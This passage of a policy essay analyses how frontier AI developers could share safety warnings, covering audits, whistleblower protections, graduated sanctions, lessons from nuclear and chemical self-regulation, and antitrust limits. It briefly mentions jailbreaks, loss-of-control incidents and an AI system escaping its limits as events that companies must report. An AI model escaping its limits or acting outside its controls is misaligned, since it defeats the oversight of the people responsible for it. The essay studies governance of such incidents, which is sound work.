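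The accord, as Mascellino reports it, does not require the auditor to check whether a company warned its rivals. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. An auditor could learn of a serious break-in from the logs, confirm that the company detected it and repaired the fault, and write a favourable report even if no other developer had heard about it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could add this check.

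Random audits could help detect withheld information. Suppose a company's log contains 400 safety events, including five that it should have shared but didn't. An auditor who compares a random 40 of the 400 with the warnings the company sent has about a 41% chance of catching at least one of the five. That chance is enough to deter withholding in the game at a discount factor of 0.9, but not at 0.8. Smaller monthly checks would probably work better than a large yearly audit, which would find many breaches too late to deter an impatient company.

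Ostrom's evidence suggests also changing who the auditors answer to. In the review by Cox and colleagues, monitors who were users or answered to them were far more common in successful cases than in failed ones. Auditors who answer to a single developer's board don't answer to the group that depends on that developer's warnings. The developers could instead pay into a common fund and let a shared body assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues already recommended in 2020 that a task force study how to conduct and fund outside audits.

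Even then, the auditors wouldn't cover the whole group. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but haven't signed the accord. The signatories include Nvidia and xAI, which were not among the Forum's six listed members.

### What employees know and whom they may tell

Employees can know about a problem long before anyone else. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. The public learned of those concerns only after the breach, from journalists. Journalists can reveal that something is wrong, but they will rarely have the technical detail that a rival's engineers need.

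California's SB 53 gives some of these employees legal protection. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Nor may it use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors at least every quarter.

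These protections are narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who happens to discover a hidden accident. They also don't cover an employee who sends the information to a rival developer or a journalist. For a sharing group, the biggest gap is that withholding a warning from competitors doesn't violate SB 53. Unless the danger is catastrophic, a safety researcher who reports that the company has ignored its voluntary sharing agreement can't rely on the law for protection.

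Under a wider reporting duty, employees could identify more failures to report. California's duty covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. *The Frontier Act*, a July 2026 House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, uses a broader definition that includes any loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. If a reporting duty used that definition, an employee could recognise a failure to report without tracing an injury back to the model.

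Developers could make withholding easier to detect without waiting for Congress. Each could sign a monthly statement that it holds no unshared information of the kinds its sharing agreement covers. An auditor could check the statement against the company's logs, and an employee who knew it was false would have a specific claim to challenge. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so a false monthly statement about such risk might also break the law.

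Such a statement would cover only what a company knows. A developer that never searches its logs could honestly sign it every month. Anthropic could have done so until August, despite its January break-in.

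## What happens to a developer that does not share?

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer should have warned its rivals about a flaw but didn't. The developer may have hidden the flaw, its staff may have misjudged it, or one team may not have told another, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. The other developers have to respond, often before they know which explanation is right.

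The long-lasting groups that Ostrom studied usually started with penalties too small to make cheating unprofitable. A farmer in Castellón whose crops were dying might have paid a few pennies for an extra hour of water. Ostrom explained why such fines worked using *quasi-voluntary compliance*, an idea that the political scientist Margaret Levi had applied to taxpayers. People obey without being forced as long as they believe that others obey too and that cheats risk punishment. A light fine is enough to maintain that belief.

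A breach can also reveal a bad rule. In one Japanese village that Ostrom describes, people entered the common forest before the permitted date because they needed poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. They settled the matter by donating to the village school. Similarly, if three developers fail to report the same kind of near miss, the problem may be the definition of a near miss.

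### The cost of a false accusation

In the five-developer game, threatening to end all sharing after one breach is dangerous when accusations can be wrong. Suppose each honest developer has a 5% chance each month of being falsely accused. The chance that none of the five is accused in a given month is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If any accusation ends sharing for good, sharing has a 23% chance of collapsing each month, lasts 4.4 months on average, and has less than a 5% chance of surviving a year.

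This risk also removes the reason to share. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, honest sharing is worth 10 if it can last forever, but only 3.3 if it has a 23% chance of ending each month. A developer that withholds its report gets 4 immediately, so it does better by withholding even if the others are certain to catch it.

A fine does less damage because the group survives it. Withholding a report saves a developer 3, so a fine F deters withholding when pF is at least 3, where p is the probability that the group catches a breach. The fine must be at least 9 if the group catches one breach in three, and at least 30 if it catches one in ten.

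But members of a voluntary group can leave instead of paying a fine. At a discount factor of 0.9, all future sharing is worth 9 to a developer today, so the largest fine it would pay is 9. To solve this, each developer could pay a deposit when it joins, and the group would take any fines from that deposit.

The group will also fine some honest developers by mistake. Suppose it fines withholding developers a third of the time and honest ones 5% of the time. Withholding then raises the chance of a fine by only 28 percentage points, so the fine has to rise to 10.6. An honest developer would lose an average of 0.53 a month, more than half of its net gain from sharing.

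Graduated sanctions reduce this problem by reserving heavy penalties for repeated breaches. With the same error rates, a developer that always withholds has an 82% chance of at least three accusations in a year, while an honest one has a 2% chance. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a developer with unusual safeguards might look suspicious every month for the same innocent reason. Someone should therefore investigate each accusation before counting it.

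### What the rules provide today

None of the Frontier Model Forum's main public documents on membership and sharing sets a penalty for withholding a warning. Its 2025 announcement describes sharing as voluntary, and its membership criteria explain how a company joins but not how the Forum could suspend or expel it. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions "information-sharing protocols and policies", but the Forum has published neither these nor the sharing agreement itself, so they may contain a penalty that outsiders can't see.

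The Forum has disclosed more about what recipients may do with a warning. Its May issue brief lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. A developer would presumably break these terms by using a rival's report to win over the rival's customers, but it might not break any by never sending a report.

Expelling a member would also cost the Forum money. Its tax return for the year to June 2024, which Siviq reproduces, shows $2 million in membership dues and almost no other income.

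The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI offers no clearer example, because reports of the plan, including Stan's, mention no enforcement powers. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out that the White House accord isn't legally binding. Stan reported that in October the leaders of the White House task force warned AI companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but they named no penalty.

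The laws on incident reporting do set penalties.

| Source | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | None published | In use since 2025 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not set out | Not publicly launched |
| White House accord and reporting statement | None named | In effect, without a legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force since January 2026 |
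| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fining powers since August 2026 |

California can fine developers with annual revenue above $500 million that fail to report an incident, make false statements about catastrophic risk or break their own published safety rules. The size of the fine depends on how serious the violation is, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

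A $1 million fine is about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year. If the state catches one hidden incident in three, the fine deters concealment only when hiding the incident saves the company less than about $333,000. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, which at the same detection rate would deter concealment that saves up to $200 million. Both amounts are upper limits, and European officials have to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted when they set a fine.

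Enforcement has barely begun, and by early December no regulator appears to have announced a fine for failing to report an AI incident. The European Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). California's November lawsuit against OpenAI covers the Hugging Face breach, but state officials had earlier said that it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That would make it hard to fine OpenAI for not reporting the breach.

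These laws don't fine a developer for concealing an accident only from its rivals, but a developer that also conceals it from the EU could be fined up to 3% of its turnover. Other developers have no published penalty between these extremes that they could impose themselves.

The federal government can already do much more than issue warnings. Its June restrictions forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, although nobody had accused Anthropic of hiding the jailbreak from its rivals.

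The powers that lawmakers propose to add are mostly severe. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies and require them to report security incidents, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Business Standard, 2026). Blocking a model may be justified when the danger is serious, but it is too severe a response to a developer that shares a warning late.

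### A possible ladder

Some membership bodies publish rules for milder discipline. EarthScope's *Bylaws* (2026) let the geophysics research consortium's board put a member on probation, suspend it or end its membership by a two-thirds vote. Voting members must also show that they participate, for example by voting in elections or serving on advisory bodies. A group of AI developers could make sending warnings a condition of membership and increase the penalties if a member keeps withholding them.

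| Step | When to use it | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | Someone suspects that a warning is missing | Staff time |
| Notice to members | The developer ignores the query or gives a poor answer | Standing among its peers |
| Loss of access to warnings | It withholds again | Protection, and the benefits of membership |
| Public notice | It persists after losing privileges | Customers' and investors' trust |
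| Referral to a regulator | It may have broken the law | Fines or restrictions on its models |

When an evaluator notices an unexplained repair to one company's model, the group's staff could privately ask the company what changed and give it three days to answer. If the repair was accidental, the question does almost no harm. A question can also prompt a company to look for something it has missed, as METR's request for records did at Anthropic. But the staff can ask about a particular flaw only if someone suspects it, and too specific a question may expose an employee who raised the concern.

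A notice to members penalizes a developer that does not share, and it also lets the other developers check their own models for the suspected flaw. Disapproval alone was often enough to stop cheating in Ostrom's laboratory experiments, but companies have more at stake than the players did. A company's lawyers may worry that a written accusation will appear in a later lawsuit, and advise the company to say as little as possible. The notice should therefore describe the flaw in detail and leave any finding of blame until after an investigation.

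Denying a developer access to shared safety warnings affects the other members differently from excluding a cheat from a fishery. The remaining fishers have more fish for themselves, whereas the remaining developers get no additional warnings and lose the excluded developer's reports.

Excluding a developer from shared safety information may harm the public much more than it harms the developer. Suppose the excluded developer's model has 100 million users, and a rival discovers a jailbreak that makes the model help with attacks on hospitals. If the rival withholds the finding to punish the developer for not sharing, patients could suffer.

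The group could instead suspend benefits that the public doesn't depend on, such as the developer's vote on new rules, its seat on the board and its use of shared research money, while still sending it urgent warnings. But a free rider would keep those warnings, the benefit it values most. A fine taken from its deposit could make up for this without leaving its users exposed.

Publicly naming a developer that withholds safety information could deter it even if it doesn't care what its rivals think. A hospital choosing between AI systems, for example, might avoid a developer that conceals dangerous flaws. But members may hesitate to accuse another member because the accusation could damage the reputation they share. The group also couldn't describe the flaw until developers had repaired it. Publishing how many warnings each member sends a year would be a milder first step, although companies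 might then send trivial reports to raise their totals.

Referral to a regulator works only if the company may have broken a law. Threatening referral could also backfire, since companies keep quiet partly because they fear regulatory penalties. The group should therefore refer only incidents that a developer illegally concealed from the government, and should never use a report against the developer that promptly submitted it. Developers might fear referral less if their liability were limited, as the White House task force has urged.

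These steps would be too slow during an attack. The Fable 5 dispute went from a private warning to a government ban within days. In urgent cases, the group could demand the missing information immediately and decide on a penalty later. It could also ask members to inquire privately before complaining to officials, unless they see an immediate danger.

### Who decides what a developer should have shared?

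People can disagree in good faith about whether an event was reportable. California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach was not, but Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under European law. OpenAI did notify the EU. The Forum's agreement has no category for accidents, so its members could also reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI owed them a report.

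For now, the company that holds the information largely decides whether to share it. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) describe companies deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes its limits. This is quick and takes few resources, but it leaves the developer to judge its own conduct.

Another problem with letting a developer's rivals judge whether it should have shared a secret is that they can't decide without learning the secret. Even if they conclude that the developer was entitled to keep it, they already know it. Water disputes in Valencia are simpler because the judges can look at a canal without taking anything from the farmer.

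The Forum's board is badly placed to judge for the same reason. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the tax return on Siviq, so an accused company would have a representative among its judges, alongside its competitors. If the Forum's six members adopted EarthScope's two-thirds rule, punishing a member would take four votes, and three members could block it. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so those three companies could block a penalty against Anthropic. Removing the accused company's vote would help unless its investors kept theirs.

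The three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face similar doubts if they ruled on a complaint against Meta or Cohere. Aidan Gomez of Cohere already objects to the leading American developers writing the rules, and he would have more reason to object if they could also punish his company.

A government agency would be more independent of the developers, and CAISI already has staff who test frontier models. But a company might fear that the agency would pass its secret to officials who could take its model off the market, as happened with Fable 5. So the agency would need a firm rule about what its staff could do with information they received only to settle a dispute.

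An independent panel seems the best choice for ordinary disputes. The developers could appoint engineers and former judges to it before any dispute arose, and bar anyone with a recent financial tie to a member. The panel would read the withheld report in confidence and decide within a few days whether the developer should share it. If so, the other members would receive the report; otherwise, they would learn only the panel's decision.

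The panel would also need a rule for doubtful cases. In the five-developer game, a report lowers its author's payoff by 3 and, if it is useful, raises the others' payoffs by a total of 4. Releasing a report benefits the group on average if it has more than a 75% chance of being useful. A jailbreak that helps with weapons could do far more damage than these numbers assume, so the panel should release a report of one even if it is much less likely to be useful, provided the members can keep it secret.

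Costs matter too, because companies will avoid a process that requires months of legal work. The Frontier Model Forum spent about $202,000 on outside lawyers in the year to June 2024, a fifth of all its spending, according to its tax return. A panel could keep costs down by limiting the length of submissions and publishing anonymized summaries of its rulings. Developers could then see how the panel had treated similar cases and might settle more disputes themselves.

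A company could appeal a fine or suspension, as brokerage firms can when FINRA disciplines them. But it would have to share an urgent warning before the appeal, because the information might be useless by the time the appeal ended.

Without access to a developer's logs, the panel might have to rely on the developer's own account of an incident. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent outside investigation, so a regulator may have the same problem. Developers would therefore need to grant the panel access to their logs when they join, since a company accused of hiding an incident has little reason to do so afterwards.

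## Why did nuclear operators police one another when chemical makers did not?

For decades, American nuclear operators have had much of what AI developers lack. Inspectors go into every plant, chief executives discuss each other's results, and a careless operator can face penalties well short of a shutdown. The operators set this up themselves after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Chemical companies started their own programme after a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984, but it expelled nobody in its first decade and did not require outside audits until 2005. According to Jennifer Nash, American trade associations have tended to impose such codes on their members when an industry has lost the public's trust. Both industries had lost it, so something else must explain the difference between them.

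### After Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but recovered in time. Nobody got the lesson to the operators in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident made learning from experience and the involvement of senior managers two of its main themes, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

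The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Joseph Rees gave the first detailed account of it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title echoes a remark by INPO's founding chairman that each company with a reactor licence "is a hostage of each other licensee". Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) uses the remark to show how an accident anywhere can harm a whole industry.

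INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants and rates each plant numerically. It has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*), so some of the inspectors normally run reactors themselves. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations (Claims Journal, 2010, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*). Michael Morris, who then chaired the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

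Plants also report equipment failures and mistakes to INPO. Its staff pick out the events that could happen elsewhere and send every plant a warning with recommended changes. Inspectors later check whether the plants have made those changes. The Frontier Model Forum has not described any such check on what its members do with a warning.

The reviews are private, so an operator can admit a weakness to the inspectors without the public learning of it, but people who live near a badly rated plant don't find out either. INPO is also no more independent of its industry than the Forum is. INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies, elected yearly by the members, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

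INPO can do more than embarrass a poor performer in front of its peers. *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (World Nuclear News) describes formal follow-up actions against operators that don't respond. It also reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay their start-up until they had fixed particular problems. The industry's collective insurance company also considers a plant's rating when it sets premiums. As a last resort, INPO can go to the regulator. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that it had done so twice by then, and one of those cases ended with the NRC ordering a shutdown.

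At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, this pressure helped to remove the utility's leaders, but only after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders that their recovery plan was inadequate. The chairman and the president both left in 1988, and the plant began to restart the following year. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, cites both INPO and the NRC in its case against the company.

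### Can INPO take the credit?

Rees considered self-regulation in the nuclear industry a surprising success, but The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit for the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to identify each plant's faults. It also stresses the additional rules and tougher enforcement that followed the accident. Some improvement was also likely after such a bad year, whatever anyone did.

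The objection is hard to answer with data because every operator joined INPO, leaving no outsiders to show how safe American reactors would have been without it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out the same problem in a draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*: in industries with few companies, almost all of them tend to adopt such a programme at once.

The best reply is that INPO did things the regulator did not. A regulator mainly checks whether a plant follows the rules, but INPO could criticise a plant that followed them all and still ran badly. INPO also obtained shutdowns and delays by persuasion, though the account of them comes from an industry news service. The regulator also treats INPO as a partner. The two jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which explains American nuclear safety to other governments.

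The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill reached a similar view about offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, concludes that oil companies will not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone can't reduce it as far as possible. The nuclear evidence is for INPO and the NRC working together, so it does not support relying on an industry body alone.

 

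### After Bhopal

Poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal on 3 December 1984 and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

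Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out that the codes required certain activities but no particular results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose how much and what kind, so using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

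King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with ten years of emissions data from 3,606 facilities. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the models more slowly. The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme had not caused.

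Two problems could explain these results. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable label, so a programme that can't keep such companies out will attract them (adverse selection). Once a company has the label, outsiders may put less pressure on it, and it can reduce its efforts (moral hazard). An AI developer with weak safeguards would have the same two reasons to join a body that asked only for promises.

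However, members may have improved slowly because their plants were harder to clean up, not because of the programme. To separate the two, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to a given plant. In their draft's example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, but it would not directly change how much Dow's plant in Louisiana pollutes. The method assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

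*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference equals about four years of reductions.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results for accidents and emissions likely differ because an explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and makes the news, while routine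 emissions do it little harm. AI developers might similarly help each other prevent spectacular incidents but neglect harms that nobody traces back to them.

Responsible Care also protected the industry's reputation well. Barnett and King examined how 92 accidents affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them 1.1%, and afterwards almost nothing. Members had opened their plants to visitors, and the association had spent millions on advertising. Unlike a fishing village, an industry whose shared resource is its reputation can restore that resource through advertising, without fixing the underlying problem.

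### What outside auditors changed

The chemical makers' association redesigned Responsible Care in 2002 and required outside certification from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years after that. By 2002 government rules already covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the old codes added little to what the law required.

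Certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other companies across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they are disappointing for a reform meant to fix the programme's main weakness.

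The auditors' task probably explains much of this. They certified that a company had a system for setting goals and checking progress, not that it polluted less, whereas INPO's inspectors watch operators at work. The auditors whom AI developers have promised to hire by 31 December 2026 could repeat the mistake if they only confirm that a developer has a procedure for handling incidents. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists impartial checks among the features of effective programmes, but also an outside threat that disciplines members.

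### Why the industries differed, and where AI fits

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong | Strong after Bhopal | Partial |
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies in 1979 | Direct | Direct |
| Technology | Similar reactors that run for decades | Many different products and processes | Similar models with secret designs, replaced within months |
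| Number of companies | Dozens, all in INPO | About 1,500, with 160 in the programme by 1996 | Six listed Forum members and several outsiders |
| Insurers | Take account of INPO's ratings | Grew wary of the whole industry after Bhopal | No comparable arrangement |
| Regulator | Can close any plant | Enforced the law, but not the programme | Few settled powers, but capable of sudden bans |

Shared fate can't explain the contrast by itself, because an accident at one chemical company hurt the others too. But nuclear operators were also tied together by the Price-Anderson Act, which requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and treats it as the reason INPO was created. That is probably an exaggeration, since in 1979 the law capped the contribution at $5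 million per reactor. The fear that another accident would end nuclear power in America must have mattered more.

AI developers are less exposed to one another's failures than nuclear operators are. When the government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, rival models stayed on sale. A law like Price-Anderson could increase that exposure. Suppose an accident led to $8 billion in claims beyond the responsible company's insurance, and five developers, including that company, had to split the bill equally. Each of the other four would owe $1.6 billion, so developers would have a strong reason to want their rivals inspected. But the company at fault would also pay only a fifth, so the law would have to charge it more than the others to keep it careful.

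AI developers resemble chemical makers most in that they compete with one another. Nuclear utilities had regional monopolies, so one in Georgia did not lose customers by helping one in Illinois run its reactor better. In the five-developer game, a report lowers the payoff of the developer that files it by 3. If 2 of that is lost competitive advantage, a regional monopoly would lose only 1, and sharing could last with a discount factor of 1/4 instead of 3/4. INPO has survived even though many states have opened their electricity markets to competition since the 1990s, so monopoly may matter more for starting such a body, which AI developers would have to do while competing, than for keeping it going.

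Nuclear operators could easily apply one another's lessons because their technology was similar, as the valve at Davis-Besse shows. A maker of industrial gases has less to learn from a maker of synthetic fibres, and outsiders struggle to compare their safety. AI developers are more like the nuclear operators in this respect, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models and different companies' agents can exploit the same software. Copying INPO's inspections would be much harder, because an engineer on loan from a rival AI developer might see how to build a better model, whereas one on loan from another utility learns little that could win customers. An AI inspectorate would probably need permanent staff who could not return to a competitor for some time.

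Most chemical companies stayed outside Responsible Care and could benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to improve it. INPO had no such outsiders, partly because a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without joining, according to Devanney. Because there are few frontier developers, AI could come closer to full membership than the chemical industry did, but only if the remaining developers had a comparable reason to join.

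Insurers can give companies a reason to improve safety if they can tell careful companies from careless ones. After Bhopal, underwriters were ready to treat even harmless chemical operations like the Bhopal plant, according to a 1985 report that Barnett and King quote. That punished careful companies along with careless ones. INPO's ratings let the nuclear industry's insurer charge careless operators more. An AI insurer would need similar ratings, and even then a higher premium would have little effect on a developer with billions in revenue unless the law or its customers required it to be insured.

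The most important difference was probably the regulator. King and Lenox suggest that INPO worked because someone could enforce its judgements, and they quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored INPO risked intervention by the NRC, which could close its plant. An operator that fixed its problems could usually keep them private. Chemical companies faced pollution laws, but ignoring Responsible Care did not make regulatory action more likely.

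AI developers know that the US government can act harshly but not what will prompt it to, and the ban on Claude Fable 5 gave them a reason to disclose less. INPO's members had the opposite incentive, because the regulator posed the greatest threat to operators that refused to fix problems that inspectors had found.

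## Does the law let rivals share, and does it protect those who report?

American regulators accept INPO as a partner, much as officials at Alanya accept the fishers' list of sites. This recognition is Ostrom's seventh principle, but competing companies can't count on it. Fishers can preserve a fishery by agreeing to catch less, while companies that agree to sell less are usually breaking the law. Even American fishers couldn't safely catch and sell fish as a group until Congress passed a law in 1934 allowing it.

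AI developers that exchange warnings don't limit what anyone sells, so they should have less to worry about from competition law. But they do have to worry that a frank report will be used as evidence in court.

### What competitors may tell each other

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Exchanges of information usually fall under this rule. Exchanges of current or future prices, costs or plans are the riskiest, because competitors can use this information to coordinate without an explicit deal.

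A developer can share a jailbreak without revealing its prices or release plans. The company that receives it can repair its model and still decide alone what to charge and when to release. But if two developers agree to delay their launches from March to June, customers wait three months longer for both models.

| What rivals do | Likely risk under US antitrust law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a working jailbreak | Low | Each company still makes its own commercial decisions |
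| Share an incident report that mentions launch plans or customers | Moderate | The commercial details could help them coordinate |
| Expel a member from a sharing group | Depends on the group's power | Competitors may be shutting out a rival |
| Agree to delay their models | High | Customers lose the benefits of competition |
| Agree on prices | Very high | Courts accept almost no justification |

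Expelling a member for free riding can carry legal risk. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative of office-supply retailers did not automatically break the law by expelling a member, unless it had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. A group that held the only copies of urgent warnings might fall under that exception, which is another reason to keep sending the warnings to suspended members.

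Security teams had similar doubts before AI. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. They said antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The Justice Department had already told an electricity research institute in 2000 that it did not intend to challenge a similar exchange.

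The agencies appear to have issued nothing comparable on AI safety by early December 2026. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include clear safe harbours for AI safety and security work in the new guidelines.

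Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust uncertainty matters. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that company lawyers can't let researchers freely contact their counterparts at a rival, and that getting an opinion from the antitrust agencies often takes months. Its writers helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in the problem being serious. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the public debate suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's members have shared warnings since 2025 without any publicly known antitrust case over it, which supports Miller's view. A company that doesn't want to help its rivals can also use legal risk as an excuse.

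### Agreeing to delay a model

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Grok's developer), claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

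The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and executives' public endorsements of the same essay may show only that they share an opinion. But the companies could owe a lot, because US courts triple damages in private antitrust cases. If ten million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for three months, the damages would be $90 million instead of $30 million.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement among developers to delay their models. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Developers would have to make much the same argument, that competition pushes them to release unsafe AI.

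The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts in November whether the law lets rivals share safety information. One thought *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* might bar courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all, while another expected the rule of reason to handle legitimate cooperation. Very few wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

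In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, which had agreed to share pollution-control technology, alleging that they had conspired to delay its development and installation. They settled without admitting guilt. An exchange about safety among AI developers could likewise become an agreement to do less safety work.

European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An agreement can escape the ban if the companies prove that it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better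 than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Sharing a jailbreak looks more like that permitted cooperation, while agreeing to a joint delay looks more like the cartel.

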